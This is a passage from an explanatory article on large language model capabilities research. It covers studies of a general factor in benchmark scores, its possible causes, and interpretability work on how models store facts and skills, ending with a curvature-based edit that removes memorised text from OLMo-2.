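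Part of this difference comes from the tests. A test with a thousand questions averages out lucky guesses, but anyone taking a dozen tests that long would get tired. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The 12 tests were also less varied than they sound, since three of them were sets of knowledge questions from the same source, and these correlated at 0.98 or 0.99.

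Later studies also find that the factor is strong on ordinary benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed July 2026 results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, including pairs that matched an academic test with one designed to resemble paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor in 156 models, but it uses data from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two results are not independent. For creative tasks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one creativity factor that explains 81.5 percent of the variance across six domains. A single factor also appears when the analysis uses only scores that a formula calculates or only scores that a language model assigns.

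*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker factor, with the first component accounting for 39 percent of the variance. The study gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, text versions of 13 laboratory tasks from psychology. In one task, the model is given a word such as "red" with the label "blue" and has to name the label. In another, it is given a series of letters and has to check whether the current one matches the letter two places back.

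| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first dimension | Share if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 8% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% | 8% |

The studies use somewhat different methods, so small differences between the rows are not meaningful. The large gap between the last row and the others probably comes from the choice of tasks. Measurement noise can weaken correlations, but 12 of the 13 laboratory tasks gave highly consistent scores.

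Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, and Zhu excluded the only benchmark with pictures because too few models had a score on it. The tests in the previous section found some of the largest weaknesses in vision, so these studies got their strong results without an ability that might not rise with the others.

### The dimensions that remain

The first component explains less of the variance when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes tests of video, computer games and operating software. Its first component explained about half the variance, and all its large weights were positive. A second component was borderline in the comparison with random data. Models scored high on it if, relative to their general level, they were good at operating software but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The author could not name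 this pattern until a colleague recognised it as Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. All ten are now old, and later models may not follow the pattern.

Researchers disagree about how many further dimensions there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks. The correlations were again mostly positive, with an average of 0.56, but three factors described them better than one. They labelled these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token), and together the three explained 82 percent of the variance. The fit was poor, as expected with so few models, although a second method better suited to small samples gave a similar grouping. *From Good Starts to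 Optimal Inference* (2026) also finds three factors, but different ones: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Zhu cites a study with eight. The number depends on which tests are included and on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors, so none of these is a definitive list of what models can do.

Some changes to a model seem to improve one ability and weaken another. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain next-token prediction. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The paper compared several possible structures and favored one in which each answer depends on a general factor plus a factor specific to the benchmark. The general factor rose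 steadily with model size. Most of the specific factors barely changed with size, apart from the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Instruction-tuned models had a much higher specific score for following instructions and a lower one for MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning, though the MuSR estimate was much less stable. These comparisons are between models that different people tuned for their own purposes, so they cannot prove that the tuning caused the trade-off.

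Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers build more specialised models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among those released in the following months, and 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. The last figure is based on only four models. Once the averages are subtracted, four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and its exact size depends largely on chance. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of dividing them into periods, the first component's share stayed above 90 percent.

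He also removed the first component from his five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten correlations then became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of trade-offs beneath the general factor. But arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this average. If the first component weights the five tests about equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and programming with school arithmetic, so there may be two groups of skills, though 19 models are too few to confirm this.

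### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 percent on task A, and 5, 10 and 15 percent on task B. On each task the middle model is exactly average and the other two are equally far from it, so the z values are the same for both tasks: −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The correlation is

r = (1.5 + 0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1

Scores on tasks A and B are perfectly correlated across these models, so the first principal component captures all of the variance. Yet the best model scores 90 percent on A and 15 percent on B. If people average 80 percent on both, that model does better than people on A and far worse on B.

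If every score on task B were 80 points higher, the models would get 85, 90 and 95 percent. The correlation would still be exactly 1, although the best model would now be strong at both tasks. Adding the points makes no difference because the calculation first subtracts each test's average from its scores. The general factor is derived from such correlations, so however large it is, it is evidence that scores improve together but not that a model is equally good at each task.

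Real scores show the same pattern. Across the eight models in the previous section's table, scores on mathematical and rule-following tasks have a correlation of about 0.90 with scores on vision tasks, even though every model does worse on vision.

### What could cause the factor

The simplest explanation is that models improve over time. If each year's models are better than last year's at everything, scores on any two tests will correlate across several years of models, whatever the reasons for the progress. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

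To remove the trend, researchers predict each score from the model's release date and analyse only how far the actual score is above or below the prediction. In Krakauer's five-benchmark data, this reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu separated the shared variance into three factors, and the first factor's portion fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. That drop is very uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Release date therefore explains part of the factor but probably not most of it. The correction may remove too much, since newer models really are more capable and the method discards that progress along with everything else that changed over time.

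Model size is a stronger candidate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the number of weights. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the first component had a correlation of about 0.80 with the logarithm of size, and removing size cut the component's share of the variance from 39 to 27 percent. An effect of size is still compatible with a single underlying ability. A larger network might have more of one general ability or room for more separate ones, and its test scores would look much the same in either case.

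Training data can make scores on different tests rise together only if some models saw more good text than others, and saw more of it on most subjects. Most models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, but the text they share cannot explain why some score higher than others.

Differences in preparation for particular tests, by contrast, weaken the factor. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because its developers trained it on more material resembling the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage. Before testing 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, they gave every model the same extra training on practice questions for that benchmark.

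They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of model pairs. With it, τ averaged 0.76, or agreement on about 88 percent of model pairs, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The first component then accounted for 86 percent of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs almost no practice questions.

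This is the best evidence that models have a common potential that uneven preparation hides. Size may still account for much of that potential. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and a network 200 times larger than another will usually learn more from any practice set. All the models were small by current standards, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

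The remaining explanation is that developers work on everything at once. Epoch AI's analysis contrasts two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

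Test scores can produce a perfect general factor even if training for one subject never helps with another. Suppose three developers spend one, two and three million dollars on training for law and the same amounts on training for coding, and each million adds 10 points to the score in that subject and nothing to the other. Law and coding scores will then correlate at exactly 1. This is an economic version of Thomson's argument that a general factor can appear without a general ability.

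There are past examples of both. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. A few years later, networks trained only to predict web text were outperforming specialised programs on one language task after another. The Epoch article treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is also weak evidence for it, because they might spend that money even if training in one field helped a great deal in others.

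One proposal is to test models on something unusual that is absent from their training data and see whether the scores follow general capability. They should in a deep world, but not in a contingent one, where the scores would be low because nobody had paid to develop that ability. However, developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model. People also tend to publicise tests on which leading models do badly, which would bias the sample towards tests whose scores do not follow general capability.

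The laboratory tasks of Hou and colleagues come close to this proposal, since few developers have a commercial reason to train for them. The result lies between the two predictions. The tasks share a dimension, and models' scores on it rise with size, but it is about half as strong as the one on ordinary benchmarks. The expected groupings of tasks added little. Scores on different tests of working memory correlate moderately in people (0.32 on average) but hardly at all in the models (0.08), although the wider comparison of such groupings in people and models was inconclusive. The test is imperfect because published versions of the tasks may have been in the training data, and because it compares the tasks with one another and with model size, not with ordinary benchmarks.

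The practice-question experiment also supports a mixed answer. Once every model had prepared, one dimension was nearly enough to describe their scores, as in a deep world. Before that, the tests often ranked the models differently, so a model's potential at a task was not the same as its skill. The most plausible reading is that scale gives a model a broad capacity to learn, and training on particular material determines how much of that capacity becomes a particular skill. Correlations between finished models can't tell us much more, so further progress requires experiments in which researchers train a model on one task and measure how its performance on others changes.

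A model could still be better at some tasks than others even if a single ability produced all its scores. In the example, that ability could help the three models a lot on task A and very little on task B.

### Predicting an ability nobody has tested

If there is a general factor, a model's scores on some tests should at least help predict its scores on others. Zhu tested this with four benchmarks that stand in for paid work, such as producing professional documents or completing jobs on a computer's command line. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a formula to four-fifths of the model configurations and used it to predict the scores of the rest. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variance, while its release date and scale alone explained 46 percent. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the figure to 81 percent, but this gain disappeared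 with some kinds of formula.

A prediction that explains 77 percent of the variance is good for comparing many models but rough for any single one. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that the formula places in the middle of the field could be anywhere from about the 18th to the 82nd percentile. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the other three work benchmarks were among the 11 predictors and some test cases were the same model as a training case at a different reasoning setting. Buyers usually choose between models released at about the same time, where the general trend over the years doesn't help.

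A more basic limitation is that Zhu needed other models' scores on a benchmark to fit the formula, so the method can predict only how a new model will do on an existing test. If nobody has measured an ability in any model, the general factor can suggest only that the strongest model will probably rank near the top. The correlation doesn't show whether that model would score 15 percent or 95 percent.

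When an ability is dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network, a developer needs to know how capable a model is, and learning that it is probably better than its predecessor helps little. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows that even the ranking of models can be uncertain in cybersecurity. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, the first component accounted for 95 percent of the variance, which suggests that any of the tasks could replace the others. But two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ranked the same ten models quite differently, although both test whether a model can rate the severity of a software flaw and identify who was behind an attack. Kendall's τ was 0.29 for rating flaws and 0.24 for identifying attackers, which means the benchmarks agreed on the order of fewer than two-thirds of the pairs of models. They extract and score answers differently,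 which may account for much of the disagreement. These are also mainly defenders' tasks, and the study does not test whether a general score predicts skill at attacking.

Any such prediction also assumes that the new model resembles the ones used to find the correlation, and developers built nearly all of those to be broadly useful. A general score will underestimate the attack skills of a modest model trained intensively on attack techniques, and overestimate those of a very capable model whose developer kept that material out of its training.

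## Where facts and skills are stored in the weights

The argument for uniform competence assumes that what a model has learned is spread across its weights rather than stored in separate modules. Test scores cannot settle this, so researchers switch off parts of the network, copy activity from one run to another, or remove units altogether, and then see which answers change.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

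Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, so the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes both parts as adding their results to a running total that later layers can read. Attention mainly moves and combines information, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

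*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a way for a feed-forward layer to retrieve something. Each of its hidden units has incoming weights, the key, which determine what activates the unit, and outgoing weights, the value, which determine what the unit adds to the running total. If x is the input vector and unit i has key kᵢ and value vᵢ, then (leaving out some constants)

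output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

The dot product x · kᵢ multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results, so it is large when the input resembles the key. The function f typically turns negative results into zero or nearly zero. In effect, the layer compares the input with all its keys at once and returns a blend of the values whose keys match. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), such a layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the vector has entries. At that ratio, a layer that takes vectors of 4,096 numbers has 16,384 key-value pairs.

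The 2020 paper conjectured that each key matches some pattern in the text and that its value makes the tokens that usually come next more likely. For instance, a unit whose key matched "the capital of France" could have a value that favours "Paris". If every fact had its own unit, a model's knowledge would be highly modular, and an engineer could delete facts one at a time.

### Three features in two dimensions

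Many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use "feature" for anything recognisable that a network represents, such as a place name or a programming language. Many think a feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity rather than to a single unit. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so a network with more than d features must let some of their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition.

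Suppose a network has to record which of three features are present, using only two units. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features that are present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

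| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the raw readings for B and C are −0.5, and the network removes this interference by setting them to zero. When A and B are both present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present they cancel out completely.

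So the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. If they occur independently and each is present in 1 percent of inputs, about 99 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the network recovers it perfectly. If each is instead present in half of inputs, then half of all inputs contain two or more features, and the network gets those inputs wrong. Real text suits the scheme because most passages mention neither chimpanzees nor tax law, and very few mention both.

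The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the two most important features a dimension each and left out the rest when features were common. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, with some interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and reports that a network may still leave some out, depending on its width and the data. Sharing units therefore lets a network represent more features, but even a network that shares all its units may represent some features less well than others and leave some out entirely.

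A space with thousands of dimensions has far more directions that are almost at right angles than a two-dimensional space does, so any two features can interfere very little. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from the shared activity of large models. These autoencoders are additional networks trained to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features. But Barez and colleagues also warn that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Units can come to respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough units for all its features.

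### The search for the location of a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for individual facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. BERT's feed-forward layers have about 37,000 hidden units in total. To score a unit on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", the researchers raised its activity gradually from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They repeated this with different wordings of the prompt and kept the units that scored highly on most of them.

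This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, while doubling their activity raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect.

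The figure of four units per fact partly reflects a choice by Dai and colleagues, who adjusted their cut-off until the average for each type of fact was between two and five. They also kept only units that many wordings of a fact shared, which assumes that a fact has one location however someone asks about it. With those units switched off, the right answer still had about 71 percent of its original probability, so most of the support for it came from elsewhere in the model.

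Two papers from 2024 tested these weak points. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to look for grammar. In BERT, it found one unit linked to the singular words "this" and "that" and another linked to the plural words "these" and "those". Switching off the plural unit also made "several" and "both" less likely. Grammar was about as localised as facts were, and in the same layers, so facts did not have a distinctive location.

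Switching the units off shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. The plural unit also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the units track which words occur together rather than store a rule.

Niu and colleagues found a similar problem with ROME, a technique that changes a fact by rewriting weights in a feed-forward layer. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They call the idea that feed-forward units store facts "at best, an oversimplification".

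Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether different wordings of a question lead to the same units. For each fact they calculated

consistency = units found for more than one wording / units found for any wording

With one fixed cut-off, 42 percent of facts in GPT-2 counted as inconsistent under all three search methods, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 percent in LLaMA3-8b. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average score of only about 0.03. Even the "consistent" facts averaged less than 0.2, so the cut-off was a lenient test of whether a fact has a fixed location.

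To check that the mismatch was real, Chen and colleagues set the weights of the units found for one wording to zero. For LLaMA3-8b's inconsistent facts, this had almost no effect on answers to the other wordings. Zeroing the units for all wordings together had a larger effect, but it also damaged answers to unrelated questions and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error. Chen and colleagues conclude that for such facts the units depend on how the question is worded, and that attention helps select which of them supply the answer.

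Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, taught models new facts, such as which real actors had appeared together in invented films. They then ran the original model and swapped in the retrained weights only while it processed certain tokens. Swapping them in for both the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while swapping them in everywhere else restored almost none. In some cases, one of the two points was enough. A model can thus attach a fact to a name as soon as it reads the name, or retrieve the fact just before it answers, and it may have learned to do both. However, the models learned these facts through retraining, and they may store what they learned in pretraining differently.

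### One fact in several formats

Chen and colleagues varied the wording of a question, while Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, varied the kind of task. They asked for the same fact in several formats, including an open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. If a model looks up every fact in one shared store, it should be able to retrieve the same facts in every format it can handle.

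Elhelo and colleagues first followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B's training, which its developers publish. The prediction failed in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and in 50.3 percent for a larger model with 32 billion weights. The 7B model also learned to handle some formats much later than others. It could complete sentences about many of the facts after 70,000 training steps, but it could not reliably judge true-or-false statements until the last stage of pretraining. The researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right, so some failures may reflect a weak grasp of the format rather than a missing fact.

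They then searched the weights of four other models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask, which is a list of on-or-off switches for every feed-forward unit and every attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer). The model's own weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the switches, to minimise

mask loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

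Each term is a penalty. Take the capital of France, asked as an open question:

- The necessity penalty is high if the model can still answer "Paris" after the mask switches off the selected parts.
- For sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters and copy in the activity that the selected parts had on the original question. The penalty is high if this does not bring "Paris" back.
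- The specificity penalty is high if the same interventions affect other capitals in open questions, or the capital of France in other formats.
- The sparsity penalty grows with the number of parts selected.

Elhelo and colleagues tested the finished masks on wordings they had not used in training. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target fact and format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying the activity into the garbled question recovered 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy. The other models and types of fact gave similar results.

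The main experiment required the masks for one fact to be completely separate. Without that rule, the units selected for two formats still overlapped by only about 5 percent on average, compared with 0.4 percent for random sets from the same layers. This is strong evidence against a single store that serves all formats in the same way. Switching off the parts specific to one format also didn't harm every fact in that format, which it should have done if those parts only translated a shared fact into the required form.

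The method is less able to show that nothing is shared. The specificity penalty steers the search away from any part that serves several formats, so the search would tend to miss a common store alongside the separate ones. Results from the training study are consistent with such a store. In the final OLMo-3-7B model, which fact was being tested accounted for 35 percent of the variation in the probability of the right answer, and the particular pairing of fact and format accounted for 23 percent. Most of the rest came from wording. Some facts were therefore easier in every format, although this may be because they appeared more often in the training text. The mask experiments also covered only well-known facts that the models could already give in every format.

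Nonetheless, the study helps explain how a model can know a fact in one format and not in another. Training on sentences that state a fact may build a route to the answer from those sentences but not from a multiple-choice question. Transfer also depends on the format in which the model first knew the fact. Facts that OLMo-3-7B first knew in a format where it had to produce the answer carried over to other formats, apart from true-or-false statements, in 40 to 90 percent of cases. The figure was 3 to 42 percent for facts it first knew in a format where it only had to choose an answer.

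Asking a model to reason before answering partly makes up for this. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parts of Gemma-2-9B needed to recall a fact in one format, direct answers became 20 to 72 percent less accurate, but answers after written reasoning became only 12 to 30 percent less accurate. Switching off the parts needed for a different format reduced the accuracy of direct answers by at most 8 percent and that of reasoned answers by 11 to 31 percent. Reasoning apparently lets a model reach a fact by several routes, so a wrong direct answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

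### Recalling an answer and working it out

If even one fact has separate routes through a model, recalling facts and reasoning might also produce different activity inside it. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks and studied the internal activity of a few of them. In one experiment, they recorded the activity of three models just before each model answered a multiple-choice question, and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from that activity.

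The classifier clearly beat always guessing the most common option on two benchmarks that mostly test factual knowledge. On two that mostly test reasoning, it barely did so for Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception, with gains of 18 and 11 percentage points on the reasoning benchmarks, against 22 and 69 on the factual ones. The difference remained when Wang and colleagues swapped the prompts for the two kinds of question. A plausible explanation is that a model often has a factual answer available immediately but must compute the answer to a reasoning problem as it writes.

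This doesn't show that knowledge and reasoning occupy different weights. Wang and colleagues didn't switch off any part of the model, and they describe their results as associations, not causes. A simple classifier can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. Such comparisons can easily mislead, as another measure in the study shows. The share of nearly inactive dimensions in the lower layers differed between benchmarks, but much of the pattern changed when every question ended with the same word. Factual and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly before or after the change.

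### Pruning a model down to Python

Whole skills have been harder to locate than single facts. Michaud and colleagues tried to shrink Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, into one that only predicts Python code. They estimated how much removing each unit would change the loss on Python files, then pruned the units that seemed to matter least. The loss rose quickly even when they pruned fairly few units, but a little more training on Python brought it back down.

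Michaud and colleagues then removed components at random. After moderate retraining, the randomly pruned model did about as well as the carefully pruned one. If the model had stored Python in one set of units and cookery in another, the careful method should have had a clear advantage. They conclude that the relevant features do not seem to sit in separate "Python" and "non-Python" units, at least not in a way their scores can detect.

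Relearning Python during retraining probably does not fully explain the results, because pruning and retraining the general model needed much less data than training a small network from scratch. But retraining can still hide differences between two damaged networks, so equal results afterwards do not prove that the damage was equal. The scores may also have been too crude, since they agreed only moderately with the actual effect of removing a unit.

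Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better, and that they did not tune the training settings for each model size. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment shows that Python ability survives the loss of many different sets of units, but not how pruning affects the model's other knowledge.

Michaud and colleagues did test for such side effects in small networks trained on two unrelated puzzles. After they removed as many units as they could while still being able to restore skill at the first puzzle, a little retraining often partly restored skill at the second as well. Although the networks had the same design and training data, how entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks pruning for one puzzle completely removed skill at the other. The researchers could also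 separate the skills deliberately by training a network further on the first puzzle with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero. They could then prune the network more heavily, and skill at the second puzzle never came back.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller ones side by side, called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

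output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight given to that output, based on the expert's score. Every token still goes through the same attention layers. This design is meant to let a model store more without doing more computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this type, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

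Developers don't normally assign subjects such as law or chemistry to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The router learns during training which experts to choose, usually under some pressure to spread tokens fairly evenly so that no expert goes unused. It chooses again for every token in every layer, so even a short sentence passes through many combinations of experts.

Mistral AI examined its model Mixtral in 2024 and found no obvious division of experts by topic. The router distributed biology abstracts and philosophy papers over the experts in much the same way. Patterns were clearer in the form of the text. For example, the spaces that indent computer code often went to the same experts. Mixtral is only one model, with just eight experts per layer, and models with many small experts may specialise more. Elhelo and colleagues cite work from 2026 that identifies experts critical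 for particular knowledge by comparing a model's answers in different languages.

A mixture-of-experts model can send different tokens to different experts, but it doesn't necessarily sort them by subject. Two words in a chemistry question may go to different experts, while commas in a contract and a poem may go to the same one.

### Spread over units but separable

The premise that knowledge is "spread over the weights and not in separate modules" treats two properties as one. Information can be spread over many units and still lie along separate directions, as a case with two units and two features shows. Let feature P have the direction (1, 1) and feature Q the direction (1, −1). If P is present with strength 3 and Q with strength 2, the activity is

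3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (5, 1)

Both features use both units equally, so neither has its own location. Anyone who knows the directions can still read both features exactly, because half the sum of the two activities gives P (3) and half the difference gives Q (2).

Suppose an engineer switches off the first unit, leaving (0, 1). The readings become 0.5 for P and −0.5 for Q, so both features are ruined. If the engineer instead subtracts everything along P's direction, the activity becomes (2, −2). The reading for P is then zero, while the reading for Q is still 2. Removing a direction can therefore separate features that look inseparable when units are removed.

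This may partly explain why Michaud and colleagues did no better by choosing units than by removing them at random. If the features that matter for Python lie along directions spread across most units, every unit contributes a little to Python and a little to everything else. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues also select units, yet they isolated single facts quite well. One reason could be that, as Barez and colleagues explain, feed-forward layers apply the function f to each hidden unit separately, which makes individual units more meaningful there than in the running total. A single fact is also much less to isolate than a programming language.

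With superposition, the separation is no longer perfect. In the example with three features, erasing A's direction would leave B readable at only 75 percent of its strength, because the two directions overlap. If the overlap between two directions of length 1 is c (their dot product), erasing one leaves the other at

remaining strength = 1 − c²

For A and B, c is −0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a typical overlap might be 0.1 or less, so erasing one direction would leave at least 99 percent of the other. But the losses add up. Erasing 50 directions at right angles to one another, each with an overlap of 0.1 with a feature, would remove half of that feature's strength.

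Real models are also less regular than these examples. According to Barez and colleagues, treating features as straight directions is a useful approximation with known exceptions. They add that a direction can change a model's behaviour without being the only place where the model represents the concept. In their example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

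An ability may therefore still be separable from others when it is stored across many weights. How cleanly it can be separated depends on how much its directions overlap with those of other abilities and how many copies of it the model has.

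## Removing one ability and keeping the others

If a model stores its abilities as overlapping directions, a researcher should be able to erase some of those directions and leave most of the model's abilities intact. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting memorised text. OLMo-2 7B is an open model with 7 billion weights, and it was not designed to have abilities removed. The edit worked, but it also weakened the model's arithmetic and recall of facts, while leaving its logical reasoning almost unchanged.

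### Erasing the directions that few inputs use

The method relies on the curvature of the loss. A model's weights can be changed slightly in one direction, meaning a particular combination of increases and decreases. If this makes the loss on a text climb steeply, the curvature for that text is high, and the model's performance on it depends on those weights staying as they are. If the loss hardly changes, the curvature is low.

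A memorised passage tends to have very high curvature in a few directions, because a small change in those directions is enough to make the model lose the exact wording. Other texts don't use those directions. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one memorised passage and zero for the other 9,999 texts in a sample, so its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of only 2 for every text has an average of 2, which is twenty times higher. Over a large sample, the directions with low average curvature are therefore the ones that few inputs use.

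Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages by running about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix they planned to edit, they recorded the vectors going in and the gradients at the output, which show how the loss would respond if the output changed. They then split the matrix into components that each link one input direction to one output direction, and gave every component a score:

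curvature score = (mean squared input along its input direction) × (mean squared gradient along its output direction)

A component scores highly if inputs often activate it and the loss is sensitive to its output. The researchers kept the highest-scoring components that together made up 60 percent of the total score and set the rest to zero. They did this in only three of the model's 32 feed-forward layers.

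The table compares the edited model's scores with its original ones. Each range covers several tests.

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the source text is supplied) | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions (the model has to remember the fact) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

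One school mathematics problem shows how narrow the damage could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. Both the original and the edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and both set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model got 260, but the edited one got 220. Some pairs of answers differed more, but the test scores also show narrow damage. On MMLU-Pro, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26 percent.

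Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78 percent of its original value on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities. We would expect this from the averaging, because a fact that appears in many texts is more likely to use directions that many inputs share.

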